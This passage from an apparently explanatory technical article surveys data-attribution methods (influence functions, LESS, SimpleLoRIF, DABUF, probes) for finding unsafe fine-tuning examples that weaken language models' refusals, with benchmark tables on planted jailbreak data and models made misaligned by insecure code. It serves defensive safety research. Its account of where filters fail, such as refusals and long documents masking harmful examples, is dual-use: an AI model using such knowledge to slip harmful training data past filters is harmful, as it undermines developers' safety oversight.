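Xia and colleagues also had to make the gradients small enough to store. A LoRA gradient for Llama 2 7B has less than 2% as many entries as the full model has parameters, but that can still be tens of millions of numbers for each example. LESS multiplies the gradient by a matrix of random 1s and −1s to get a list of 8,192 numbers. This random projection roughly preserves dot products because the errors it introduces tend to cancel. A developer can store these lists and use them to score the examples against a new reference set without recomputing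 the training gradients. Xia and colleagues kept the 5% of examples that scored highest for a useful skill, whereas a safety filter uses unsafe references and removes the highest-scoring examples.

### Methods without gradients

Computing gradients requires a backward pass through the model for every example, while representation similarity needs only the forward pass. As a model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. The method measures the cosine similarity between the activations of a training example, for instance at its last token, and those of the reference examples. Jiao and colleagues class it as a baseline and not as an attribution method because it doesn't estimate what training would change.

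A probe replaces the reference examples with a single direction in the model's activations. One way to find this direction is to average the activations over answers that show a behaviour, average them over answers that do not, and subtract the second average from the first. The score of a new example is the dot product of its activations with the probe.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows how probes are related to influence functions. It starts from a weakness of ordinary influence scores, which can pick up incidental details of the reference output. In one case, a model answered a question about revenge by recommending an illegally bought weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. An influence function traced this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. When Kowal and colleagues instead measured influence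 on an "evil" direction, the most influential groups were about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the loss on a reference output with the strength of a concept. Let a(x) be the model's activations at a chosen layer for a test text x, and let v now stand for the probe. The strength of the concept is v·a(x), and the effect of giving more weight to training example z is

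−∇(v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

The minus sign now matters because only one of the two gradients comes from a loss. Kowal and colleagues omit it from their formulas, but without it a high score would mean that training on z weakens the concept.

They then simplify the formula until it needs no gradients. They first replace H with the identity matrix, as TracIn in effect does. This ignores how the other training data would limit the change in the model's parameters. The formula becomes −∇(v·a(x))ᵀg(z).

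The chain rule splits each gradient into two parts. Let J_x and J_z be the matrices that show how the activations for x and z respond to the parameters, and let d(z) be the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activations. The score becomes

−vᵀM d(z), where M = J_x J_zᵀ.

The matrix M describes how a parameter change that shifts the activations on z also shifts those on x. Kowal and colleagues replace M with the identity matrix too, which leaves −v·d(z), so the test text x no longer appears in the formula. This amounts to assuming that a shift learned from one text carries over unchanged to every other.

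That is a large assumption for a training example that advises spraying oil on brake discs. A developer wants to know whether training on it will change answers unrelated to cars, and M contains the information about how far the change spreads. Kowal and colleagues found that the simplified methods worked well when the training data resembled the test questions but were unreliable when it did not, as with wrong answers to school maths problems.

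The remaining gradient, d(z), still requires a backward pass. Training on z pushes the activations away from those of the answer y′ that the model would give now and towards those of the training answer y. Kowal and colleagues therefore treat −d(z) as roughly proportional to the difference between the two. For a prompt q, this gives

v·[a(q, y) − a(q, y′)],

which is the projection difference that Chen, Arditi and colleagues had already proposed in *Persona Vectors* (2025). This step is a plausible substitution and not a strict derivation, since the loss gradient need not point exactly from one answer to the other.

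Finally, a developer can avoid generating y′ by dropping its term and scoring each example by v·a(q, y) alone. Kowal and colleagues call this the vector filter. Suppose a user asks for a villain's speech, and the training answer scores 5.0 on a probe for malice. The model's own speech would score 4.8, so the projection difference is only 0.2 and the model has little left to learn. The brake advice scores only 3.0, but the model's own answer would score 0.5, a difference of 2.5. The vector filter therefore ranks the harmless speech above the dangerous advice, while the projection difference reverses the order.

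### SimpleLoRIF

Reddy and colleagues introduced SimpleLoRIF in October 2026 to compute gradient scores for fine-tuning sets of about a million examples. It is a reduced version of LoRIF, by Li, Le and colleagues, and compresses each layer's gradient in two stages.

For each token, a layer receives a list of inputs x, and the backward pass produces a list δ showing how the loss would change with each of the layer's outputs. The gradient of the layer's weights is the sum of the tables δxᵀ over all tokens. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, this gradient has about a million entries. SimpleLoRIF uses fixed random matrices to shorten every x and δ to 32 numbers before multiplying them and adding up the products. This produces a 32 × 32 table of 1,024 numbers without building the full gradient. Researchers call this a two-sided projection because it shortens both x and δ.

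The method then approximates the table as the product of one column, u, and one row, w, each with 32 numbers. This rank-1 approximation reduces storage from 1,024 numbers per layer to 64. Comparing two tables also takes less computation, because their dot product is (u·u′)(w·w′). For example, the table with rows (6, 2) and (3, 1) is the product of u = (2, 1) and w = (3, 1), and the table with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) is the product of u′ = (1, 0) and w′ = (1, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 6 + 2 = 8, and the formula gives 2 × 4 = 8. SimpleLoRIF adds up these dot products over the layers.

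Real gradients are not exactly products of one column and one row, so the approximation loses information. But Li, Le and colleagues found on the small model GPT-2 that, for the same number of stored values, a larger projection with one column and one row gave better results than a smaller projection with several of each. Reddy and colleagues found that projection size had little effect in their test.

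LoRIF also corrects for curvature, but Reddy and colleagues drop this correction because they only need to rank the examples. They also save computation by computing gradients for only the last four transformer blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up a language model. The backward pass starts at the output, so it can stop after these four blocks.

They chose four blocks by experiment. After training a model on maths problems, they checked whether closeness to the training data in gradient space predicted which test problems the model had newly learned to solve. The ROC-AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and using six or eight added little. A score of 0.684 is modest, and because the experiment concerned maths, it does not show whether the last four blocks are the right ones for detecting unsafe behaviour.

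### Can large models' scores be trusted?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. In one experiment they fine-tuned two 7B chat models on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. They then used each method to rank the training examples by how responsible they were for harmful answers from the fine-tuned models. The table gives the results for the mix with 230 harmless examples, where 8% of the data was harmful. "Top example" is how often the highest-ranked example was harmful, and "top 20" is the share of the 20 harmful examples that ranked in the top 20.

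| Method | Llama 2, top example | Llama 2, top 20 | Mistral, top example | Mistral, top 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient dot product | 0.1% | 13.4% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
| LiSSA (iterative estimate of H⁻¹) | 0.3% | 14.3% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| DataInf | 7.3% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Representation similarity | 97.7% | 51.3% | 96.0% | 16.1% |
| Random choice | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The gradient methods performed close to chance, and on Llama 2 two of them almost never ranked a harmful example first. For an answer about insider trading, DataInf ranked a list of ways to recycle paper highest. Representation similarity nearly always ranked a harmful example first, but a filter has to find all of them. Its top 20 included about half of them on Llama 2 and only 16% on Mistral.

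The recycling tips are unlikely to have weakened the model's refusals in this experiment, although harmless data can do so. After training on the harmless examples alone, Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 0.48%, compared with 90.48% after training on the mixture. The harmful examples weakened the refusals, and the gradient methods missed them. However, the experiment does not show how LESS would have performed, because the gradient methods, as Li, Zhao and colleagues define them, do not correct for the length of the gradients.

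Li, Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. Estimates of H⁻¹ contain large errors in models of this size, and it is unclear whether fine-tuning has converged. The most fundamental reason, in their view, is that influence functions measure changes in the parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. A better approximation of H would not solve that problem.

Reddy and colleagues reply that a filter does not need accurate influence estimates, because it uses the scores only to rank examples. They are right about scale, since the filter would remove the same examples if every score were ten times too large. But leaving out the curvature can change the ranking, as it did for A and B, so their reply does not justify omitting it.

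Li, Le and colleagues measured how much this matters on GPT-2. They trained models on different subsets of the data and checked how well each method's scores predicted the ranking of the models' outputs. The rank correlation was 0.394 for EK-FAC and 0.312 for LoGRA, which combines projected gradients with a curvature correction. It was 0.058 for the plain dot product, which omits the correction, and 0.010 for representation similarity. Because rank correlation ignores scale, the dot product's low result reflects poor ranking rather than wrongly scaled scores.

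The difference was smaller on the 7B version of Olmo 3, where Li, Le and colleagues used a test that needed less compute. They trained the model for one more step on the highest-ranked examples and measured how much more likely the target answer became. The plain dot product scored 0.411 and LoGRA scored 0.546. This test somewhat favours the dot product, because the TracIn derivation predicts the effect of exactly one step.

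Representation similarity came last in both of these tests, although it was best at finding harmful examples. In Li, Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the harmful training examples resembled the harmful answers, so a method that finds similar text had an advantage. The GPT-2 test instead used ordinary encyclopedia text and measured how well each method identified data that would change the model's predictions, and similarity barely helped with this. Jiao and colleagues also found that no single method was best on every task.

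An imperfect ranking can still be useful when a filter removes thousands of examples, because some of the errors average out. A filter whose scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the true effects achieves about 40% of the benefit of a perfect ranking over random removal, assuming that the effects of examples add up and that scores and effects are both normally distributed. Li, Le and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.397 between LoRIF's scores and the effects of removing single examples. With a correlation of 0.06, a filter would achieve only 6%. Reddy and colleagues nevertheless obtained safer models after filtering with the uncorrected dot product, so its ranking may be better for unsafe behaviour than for encyclopedia text.

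The effects of individual examples cannot simply be added to get the effect of removing a group. Koh and Liang's formula describes the effect of a tiny change in one example's weight, and they left the removal of large groups as an open question. If a hundred examples teach the model the same harmful behavior, removing fifty may change little because the other fifty still teach it.

The ranking also depends on which model produced the unsafe reference outputs. Reddy and colleagues used gradients from models trained on insecure code to separate the insecure examples from secure ones. A Mistral model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.865 with its own harmful answers as references and 0.832 with a Qwen model's answers. The Qwen model scored 0.604 with its own answers but 0.247 with Mistral's, which means it usually ranked secure code as more harmful than insecure code.

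## Choosing the unsafe examples that attribution looks for

Attribution compares every training example with a reference set, so the developer must first choose that set. The choice defines "unsafe" for the filter, much as a harm taxonomy does for a moderation classifier. If the set contains ten answers about burglary and fraud, the filter gives high scores to data that makes criminal instructions more likely. It is unlikely to give a high score to the biography of the surgeon labeled "nurse". To find that entry, the developer would need reference biographies with biased labels.

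Unlike a taxonomy, a reference set can define a harm that nobody has described, if someone can identify a few examples of it.

### Where the examples come from

The model's own bad outputs are the most direct source of unsafe examples, because they show the behaviour the developer wants to remove. For their experiment on insecure code, Reddy and colleagues asked the misaligned models questions unrelated to programming. A Claude model reviewed the answers, and the researchers kept only the clearly misaligned ones. They then scored each training example by its average similarity to all the answers they had kept.

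User reports supply outputs from a deployed model. A customer might complain that the assistant told him to spray oil on his brake discs, and the log would contain both the question and the answer. Reports can reveal harms that no test anticipated, but they cover only what users notice, so they miss bad advice that the user believes.

Labeled datasets contain requests and answers that people or models have already judged. SafeRLHF, for example, marks answers as safe or unsafe, and Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 of its unsafe answers as references for filtering the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data. Much smaller sets can work. Jiao and colleagues used 10 to 30 references per dataset, and He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found in *What is in Your Safe Data?* that ten harmful answers, which could be written by hand, were enough.

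SafeRLHF also includes labels for the type of harm. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a team building a medical assistant could remove only the data whose nearest reference falls under "Endangering Public Health". This is convenient, but it reintroduces a predefined taxonomy.

A developer can also take reference examples from the training data itself by running a classifier over it and having people check what the classifier flags.

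### How neutral words dilute the signal

An unsafe answer consists mostly of harmless words. Each token contributes its own gradient, and the gradient of the answer combines them all.

Suppose an answer about forcing a lock has 100 tokens. Five of them carry the dangerous instruction, and each contributes 3 to the gradient in the unsafe direction. The other 95 are words such as "the", "first" and "door", and each contributes 1 in a neutral direction at right angles to the unsafe one. The summed gradient is (15, 95), with a length of √(15² + 95²) = 96.2. Its cosine with the unsafe direction is 15/96.2, or 0.16. Although each unsafe token contributes three times as much as a neutral one, the gradient points almost entirely in the neutral direction.

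A filter that uses this answer as its reference will make serious mistakes. Harmless instructions for fitting a new lock, written in the same style, have a gradient of (0, 95) and a cosine of 0.99 with the reference. A dialogue in which two thieves explain the same break-in might share the unsafe part of the gradient, but the part from its neutral tokens could point in a third direction. Its cosine with the reference would then be only 225/9,250, or 0.02.

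The problem comes from neutral tokens that point in the same direction. If all 95 pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would have a length of only about √95 ≈ 9.7, and the answer's cosine with the unsafe direction would be 0.84. Real answers fall between these cases. Kowal and colleagues traced the revenge answer to training data about legal terms and tax relief, which shows that the problem occurs in practice.

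Averaging several references helps if each has a different neutral direction. With k such references, the cosine between their average and the unsafe direction is

15 / √(15² + 95²/k),

which is 0.45 for ten references and 0.65 for thirty. Features that all the references share, such as numbered steps, do not cancel.

Averaging over too many kinds of harm creates a different problem, because the average matches each kind only weakly. If a reference set covers 16 kinds of harm with equally strong but unrelated unsafe directions, the average has a cosine of only 0.25 with each direction. He and colleagues took their ten references from a single category, illegal activities, and speculate that this made the average less noisy. Reddy and colleagues instead sorted their references into clusters with similar gradients and compared each training example with the centre of each cluster. An example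 that closely matches one kind of harm can then score highly even if it is unlike the others.

### Labeled answers and the model's own answers

Jiao and colleagues measured how much the source of the references matters. They added fewer than 100 unsafe examples from one of three datasets to 10,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a small open model, on the mixture. They ranked the training data twice, once using labeled reference answers held out from the same dataset as the unsafe examples, and once using unsafe answers that the model itself had generated. An LLM judge had given all the generated answers the worst safety score. The table gives the AUPRC on two of the datasets, XSTest-response and JailbreakBench.

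| Method | XSTest, labeled | XSTest, model's own | JailbreakBench, labeled | JailbreakBench, model's own |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient dot product | 0.483 | 0.006 | 0.999 | 0.004 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.647 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| LESS | 0.724 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 0.002 |
| DataInf | 0.487 | 0.006 | 0.999 | 0.004 |
| EK-FAC | 0.497 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 0.007 |
| Random ranking | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

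With the model's own answers, no method did better than chance. Most JailbreakBench scores are well below chance, which means the planted examples ranked near the bottom, whereas random noise would have scattered them through the ranking. Perhaps the model's answers resembled the 10,000 ordinary conversations in style, so those conversations scored highest, like the instructions for fitting a lock.

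On the third dataset, ToxicChat, using the model's own answers instead of labeled ones lowered LESS's score from 0.388 to 0.097 but raised the dot product's score, which had been only 0.084.

The near-perfect scores on JailbreakBench probably overstate the value of labeled answers. The references and the planted examples came from the same dataset, and Jiao and colleagues suggest that the planted examples were easy to find because they were highly structured. A developer looking for unsafe data of unknown origin would not have such closely matched references.

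The low scores may also be partly right. Pythia-1B answered 38.7% of the JailbreakBench requests unsafely after training on the mixture, and 33.3% after training on the ordinary conversations alone. Most of its unsafe answers would probably have appeared without the planted examples, so even a perfect attribution method might not trace those answers to them, and the test would count that as a failure.

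The models' own answers worked better where the training data had clearly caused the behaviour. Reddy and colleagues obtained a ROC-AUC of 0.865 with the misaligned Mistral model, but 0.431 when they took the gradients from the same model before it was trained on insecure code.

A model's own answers have another weakness, which grows as the model misbehaves more often. For a given request, let P be the probability of an unsafe answer, and let u and s be the average gradients of the model's unsafe and safe answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. The average over all possible answers is zero, because their probabilities must always add up to one. Therefore

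Pu + (1 − P)s = 0.

If P is 0.95, u is only 1/19 as long as s. Each answer still has its own gradient, but most of it reflects how that answer happens to be worded. A handful of such answers may therefore give a developer little useful signal, even though the model produces them very often.

This is awkward because people may first notice a new kind of harm in a model's outputs, before anyone has built a labeled dataset for it.

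### Finding references with a classifier

Pan and colleagues' method, DABUF, chooses its references according to how complicated the model's outputs are. When a model names an occupation, the output is a word or two with almost nothing neutral in it, so DABUF uses the output itself. Jailbreak answers are long and mix unsafe content with ordinary language. For these, DABUF takes its references from the training data:

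1. Llama Guard 3 scores every training example, and those it flags as unsafe become candidates.
2. People read the candidates and discard the false alarms.
3. The confirmed examples form the reference set, and DABUF ranks the training data by how similar each example's gradient is to theirs.

The jailbreak procedure therefore depends on the kind of classifier that Pan and colleagues set out to replace, though the classifier can be less accurate than ordinary filtering requires. It can miss many unsafe examples because attribution needs only a few to start from, and the human check removes its false alarms. But it must find some examples of each kind of harm. If Llama Guard flags the burglary answers but misses the brake advice, the reference set will contain no bad advice about cars. Attribution will then find such advice only if its gradients resemble those of burglary answers. The developer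 must also complete a full classifier run before attribution begins.

### Separating critical tokens from neutral ones

Human checking confirms that a reference is unsafe but doesn't remove its neutral words. The later version of Pan and colleagues' paper, published at ICML 2026 as *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, addresses this with a method called Denoised Representation Attribution. The method first represents each text by its hidden states (the model's activations) or its gradient. It distinguishes critical tokens, which make a text unsafe, from neutral ones, such as stop words and benign facts. It then reduces the noise from neutral tokens in both the references and the training examples before measuring how similar they are.

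In the lock example, removing the neutral tokens from the reference alone would raise its cosine similarity with the thieves' dialogue from 0.02 to 0.16. Removing them from both texts would raise it to 1. The instructions for fitting a lock would have no unsafe part left to match.

Cleaning the training examples matters most when they differ in length. An answer's gradient has a cosine of 0.71 with the unsafe direction if five of its 20 tokens are unsafe, but only 0.03 if five of 500 are. Attribution could therefore miss the same instruction in a long document, even with a perfectly clean reference.

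The hard part is deciding which tokens are critical. "Spray", "oil" and "brake" all appear in sound advice about cars, but their combination makes the brake advice harmful. A method that kept only alarming words would discard all three.

Other researchers have moved from whole texts to tokens or activations. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues found that standard influence functions were ineffective at finding harmful training records, and adapted them to score individual tokens. Their method suppresses the harmful tokens during training, which could preserve the rest of a useful document. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* uses activations and their gradients instead of parameter gradients, which it describes as noisy and computationally demanding.

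He et al. used a much simpler method, computing gradients from only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether the model is refusing or complying. If all five unsafe tokens in the lock example were among the first ten, the gradient would be (15, 5) and its cosine with the unsafe direction would be 0.95. This shortcut works for jailbreak answers that begin by agreeing to a dangerous request, but it would fail on an answer that gives two sensible sentences about squealing brakes and then recommends oiling them in the third.

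### Subtracting similarity to refusals

Another remedy leaves the neutral tokens in place and tries to cancel them. He and colleagues pair each harmful reference answer with a safe answer to the same request, usually a refusal. They average the gradients of the harmful answers to get g_harm and those of the safe answers to get g_safe. The averages serve as two anchors, and the score of a training example z is

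score(z) = g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe.

This equals g(z)·(g_harm − g_safe), so anything the two anchors share cancels. We can add a third direction, for refusing, to the lock example. If the harmful anchor is (15, 95, 0) and the safe anchor is (0, 95, 15), with the components in the order unsafe, neutral and refusing, their difference is (15, 0, −15). The table uses raw gradients for simplicity, although He and colleagues normalise theirs.

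| Training example | Harmful anchor only | Harmful minus safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instructions for fitting a lock | 9,025 | 0 |
| Thieves' dialogue | 225 | 225 |
| Refusal to explain a break-in | 9,025 | −225 |

If the filter used only the harmful anchor, it would remove the refusal and the harmless instructions before it removed the dialogue. Subtracting the safe anchor ranks the dialogue first for removal and the refusal last.

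The neutral parts of the two anchors cancel completely only if they are the same. A one-sentence refusal and a page of instructions have different neutral parts, even when they answer the same request. Using only the first ten tokens of each answer makes them more comparable.

He and colleagues tested the formula by fine-tuning a Llama 2 chat model on either the top or bottom 100 harmless-looking examples in the ranking. With only the harmful anchor, the ranking failed to identify the more harmful examples, as the top ones led to an attack success rate of 46.6% and the bottom ones to 53.1%. With both anchors, the rates were 66.5% and 3.8%.

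Safe answers are easy to produce, because a well-behaved model will refuse as many harmful requests as the developer gives it. But using them changes what the filter selects. A harmful answer differs from a refusal in complying with the request as well as in its harmful content, and a helpful list of desk tips also complies. A developer searching for innocent data that weakens refusals may want such examples near the top of the ranking, but they are false alarms for one who only wants to remove dangerous instructions.

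## Finding planted jailbreak examples

A jailbreak gets a model to answer a harmful request it should refuse. To test whether a filter can find training examples that teach this, researchers plant a few dozen harmful answers among thousands of ordinary conversations, so they know what the filter should remove. Pan and colleagues tested DABUF this way, and Jiao and colleagues included a similar test in DATE-LM with more datasets and attribution methods. The two teams share two members, so the second test is not fully independent of the first. In DATE-LM, WildGuard was better on average than the attribution methods at finding the planted examples, while in Pan and colleagues' test, DABUF and WildGuard each led on one dataset. In both tests, the models retrained after attribution-based selection were usually safer.

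### The DABUF experiment

Pan and colleagues took 41,573 ordinary conversations from UltraChat 200k, a heavily filtered fine-tuning dataset, and added examples from either ToxicChat, which contains prompts and responses from real conversations with a chatbot, or XSTest-Response, which contains language models' responses to a fixed list of test prompts. They also took safety demonstrations from each source, which make the task harder, and set aside some harmful prompts from each to test the retrained models.

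| | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary conversations | 41,573 | 41,573 |
| Safety demonstrations | 127 | 121 |
| Unsafe examples | 97 | 65 |
| Unsafe share of training data | 0.23% | 0.16% |
| Test prompts | 30 | 20 |

The paper reports an unsafe share below 0.025%, but its counts give 0.23% and 0.16%. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point. At the shares given by the counts, a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.002, so any score above 0.1 is far better than chance.

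DABUF had an AUPRC of 0.520 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.445 for WildGuard. WildGuard scored higher on XSTest-Response, with 0.859 to DABUF's 0.741. Pan and colleagues' claim that DABUF outperforms existing detectors "by up to 7.5%" refers to the ToxicChat result.

WildGuard had an advantage on XSTest-Response because the same researchers produced both. The classifier and the dataset probably share a definition of a harmful response, and a developer's own data might not follow that definition. For ToxicChat, Pan and colleagues treat the jailbreak label as a judgement on the response, but if some of the attempted jailbreaks failed, some of the 97 "unsafe" examples are refusals. That would lower the score of any method that correctly recognises a refusal.

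DABUF had an advantage on both datasets because its references are unsafe examples that people had already confirmed in the training data. Pan and colleagues include these examples when they compute recall over the planted examples, so DABUF gets credit for finding them again. A reference example will score highly even if it has nothing in common with the others, because it is part of the average it is compared with. If ten references have gradients of equal length that point in unrelated directions, each has a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with their average, while an unrelated example has a cosine of about zero.

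Results from DATE-LM suggest that this credit may be large. LESS, which computes nearly the same score as DABUF, used separate references there and reached at most 0.326 on ToxicChat when the data included safety demonstrations. Yet the task should have been easier, because the same number of unsafe examples made up about four times as large a share of the data. The models also differed, so the references may not explain the whole gap.

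A fairer comparison would also have people check WildGuard's highest-ranked examples. For DABUF, people read fewer than 200 candidates from Llama Guard, and they could read as many from WildGuard in a day. On XSTest-Response, Llama Guard alone caught 57 of the 65 unsafe examples, the same number DABUF caught after also computing gradients.

The 2026 version of the work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, replaces DABUF with Denoised Representation Attribution. It reports that the new method filters jailbreaks and finds gender bias significantly better than earlier attribution methods. It also reports better results than the leading detectors, most of which are moderation classifiers. DABUF trailed WildGuard by 0.118 on XSTest-Response, so the new method would have to improve on DABUF by more than that to overtake WildGuard.

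### Adding refusals to the data

Jiao and colleagues planted 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-Response and 70 from JailbreakBench, putting each set in a separate copy of their 10,000 UltraChat conversations. They repeated the test after adding 66, 121 and 100 safety demonstrations from the same sources, respectively. The table gives the average AUPRC over the three datasets.

| Method | Without safety demonstrations | With safety demonstrations |
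|---|---:|---:|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.525 | 0.483 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| LESS, Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| LESS, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Representation similarity, Pythia-1B | 0.672 | 0.498 |
| Representation similarity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |

The safety demonstrations hardly affected WildGuard and Llama Guard, but they lowered the score of LESS by 0.19 to 0.26 and that of representation similarity on the 8B model by 0.40. Jiao and colleagues found many refusals among the 100 examples that the attribution methods ranked highest for Llama 3.2 1B.

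With Pythia-1B, nearly all of the decline in LESS's average score came from JailbreakBench, where its score fell from 1.000 to 0.484. On ToxicChat it fell from 0.388 to 0.326, and on XSTest-Response it rose slightly, from 0.724 to 0.734, although that dataset received the most refusals.

Adding safe examples to a fixed ranking can never increase AUPRC, so a rise means the ranking must have changed. The ranking depends on the model's gradients, and fine-tuning with the 121 refusals changes them. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding refusals raised LESS's score on XSTest-Response from 0.615 to 0.744 but cut its score on JailbreakBench from 0.767 to 0.114. Even a filter that ranked all 100 JailbreakBench refusals first, then the 70 harmful answers, then the ordinary conversations would have scored 0.24, so LESS must also have ranked many ordinary conversations above the harmful answers.

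In the benchmark, GradSafe, a detector that examines the gradients of safety-critical parameters, has exactly the same score with and without refusals on each of the three datasets. This could happen only if all 287 refusals ranked below every unsafe example, which is implausible for a method with an average AUPRC of 0.546. The figures may have been copied from one table to the other.

Gradient methods did not improve with a larger model. On Llama 3.1 8B, representation similarity beat all of them in both settings. This fits the claim in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that parameter gradients are noisy.

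### Why attribution mistakes refusals for harmful answers

Suppose the reference answer explains how to force a neighbour's lock. A safety demonstration might reply to the same question that the assistant can't help force a neighbour's lock, that breaking into a flat is a crime, and that a tenant who has lost a key should call a locksmith. Training on this refusal makes the model less likely to start complying. It also makes words about locks, flats and break-ins more likely, and the refusal contains many more of these than words that determine whether it complies.

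For example, the opening of the harmful answer might contribute 3 to its gradient in a "comply" direction, and the remaining words might contribute 10 in a "break-in" direction. The refusal would then contribute −3 in the "comply" direction and 10 in the "break-in" direction. A list of desk tips also complies, so it would contribute 3 in the "comply" direction, but its other words would contribute 10 in a third direction unrelated to break-ins.

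| Training example | Comply | Break-in | Desks | Cosine with the harmful answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful answer | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | −3 | 10 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Desk tips | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0.08 |

A filter based on these scores would remove the refusal long before it removed the desk tips, even though the refusal is the only one of the three examples that teaches the model to refuse.

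The score may still accurately estimate how training on the refusal would change the probability of the reference answer's words, which is what gradient attribution measures. The refusal may make most of those words more likely. But the model will produce the harmful answer only if it first begins to comply, and the score gives no extra weight to the words that begin compliance.

The examples that Jiao and colleagues print have this structure. In one, a user asks how to treat women as the Taliban did, and the assistant declines, repeating the request almost word for word, and then condemns the treatment. A harmful example about denying the Rwandan genocide also begins by repeating the request. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution is highly sensitive to similar style, even when the intent differs.

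Representation similarity on Llama 3.1 8B shows how high a method can score by separating the added examples from UltraChat, even if it can't tell harmful answers from refusals. A method that separated them perfectly would rank all the added examples first, in random order, and its AUPRC would be about equal to the unsafe share of those examples. For ToxicChat, this is 97 / (97 + 66), or 0.60.

| Dataset | Without refusals | With refusals | Recognising only the source |
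|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ToxicChat | 0.989 | 0.602 | 0.60 |
| XSTest-Response | 0.999 | 0.638 | 0.35 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.980 | 0.514 | 0.41 |

On ToxicChat, representation similarity did no better than this hypothetical method. It did somewhat better on JailbreakBench and much better on XSTest-Response, so it detected some difference between harmful answers and refusals there. But its near-perfect scores in the tests without refusals came largely from differences between the datasets the examples were drawn from. Those differences would not help a developer whose harmful and harmless examples come from the same source.

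WildGuard avoids the confusion because it classifies harmful responses and refusals separately. Attribution methods might reduce it by subtracting similarity to refusals, as *What's in Your "Safe" Data?* does. The attribution methods in DATE-LM used only unsafe references, so the benchmark doesn't show how much this would help.

### The models after retraining

Pan and colleagues removed the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the models and tested them on held-out harmful prompts. Before filtering, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to about 93% of the ToxicChat test prompts. Filtering with DABUF gave the lowest attack success rates. On XSTest-Response, Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of 5% after filtering with DABUF and 50% after filtering with Llama Guard, although both methods had caught 57 unsafe examples.

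Many of the other differences are too small to interpret. With 30 test prompts, each prompt accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so rates of 86.7% and 90% differ by only one prompt. With 20 prompts, each accounts for 5 points, so the gap between 5% and 50% is nine prompts. If two models had the same underlying rate, testing each on 20 prompts would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. This calculation doesn't account for random variation between training runs, but in the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, changing the seed moved the compliance rate by nine points, much less than the 45-point gap here.

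Jiao and colleagues removed only the 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained three models on each dataset. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent. "No unsafe data" means a model trained on the 10,000 ordinary conversations alone.

| Model and dataset | Unfiltered | No unsafe data | WildGuard | LESS | Representation similarity |
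|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-1B, ToxicChat | 9.3 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 8.7 |
| Pythia-1B, XSTest-Response | 74.0 | 62.0 | 80.0 | 58.0 | 60.0 |
| Pythia-1B, JailbreakBench | 38.7 | 33.3 | 48.0 | 42.0 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ToxicChat | 17.3 | 11.3 | 17.3 | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, XSTest-Response | 68.0 | 52.0 | 66.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, JailbreakBench | 52.7 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.3 | 54.0 |
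| Llama 3.1 8B, ToxicChat | 40.7 | 32.0 | 27.3 | 22.7 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest-Response | 86.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, JailbreakBench | 60.0 | 56.0 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 74.0 |
| Average | 49.6 | 40.1 | 48.9 | 40.7 | 47.1 |

Filtering with LESS gave a lower attack success rate than filtering with WildGuard in all nine comparisons. On the average grade, which also counts answers graded below 5, LESS did better in seven comparisons, the two tied in one, and WildGuard was ahead by only 0.01 in the other.

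On average, filtering with WildGuard barely improved on no filtering, while filtering with LESS worked almost as well as leaving out all the unsafe data. The LESS result is surprisingly good, because LESS could have removed at most 30 of the 97, 66 or 70 unsafe examples.

However, all this retraining used data without safety demonstrations, where attribution makes the fewest mistakes. If the data had included refusals, some of the 30 examples that LESS removed would probably have been refusals, and removing them might have made the model less safe. DABUF's results are more useful here because its training data did include safety demonstrations.

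### Why detection and safety came apart

AUPRC measures the whole ranking, but the DATE-LM retraining test used only the top 30 examples. LESS had an AUPRC of 0.724 on XSTest-Response with Pythia-1B, and a ranking can have that score even if its top 30 examples are all unsafe and its mistakes come later. WildGuard's advantage in detection may therefore lie below the top 30, where the ranking had no effect on the retrained model. This could explain why WildGuard did no better than LESS in the retraining test, but not why it did worse.

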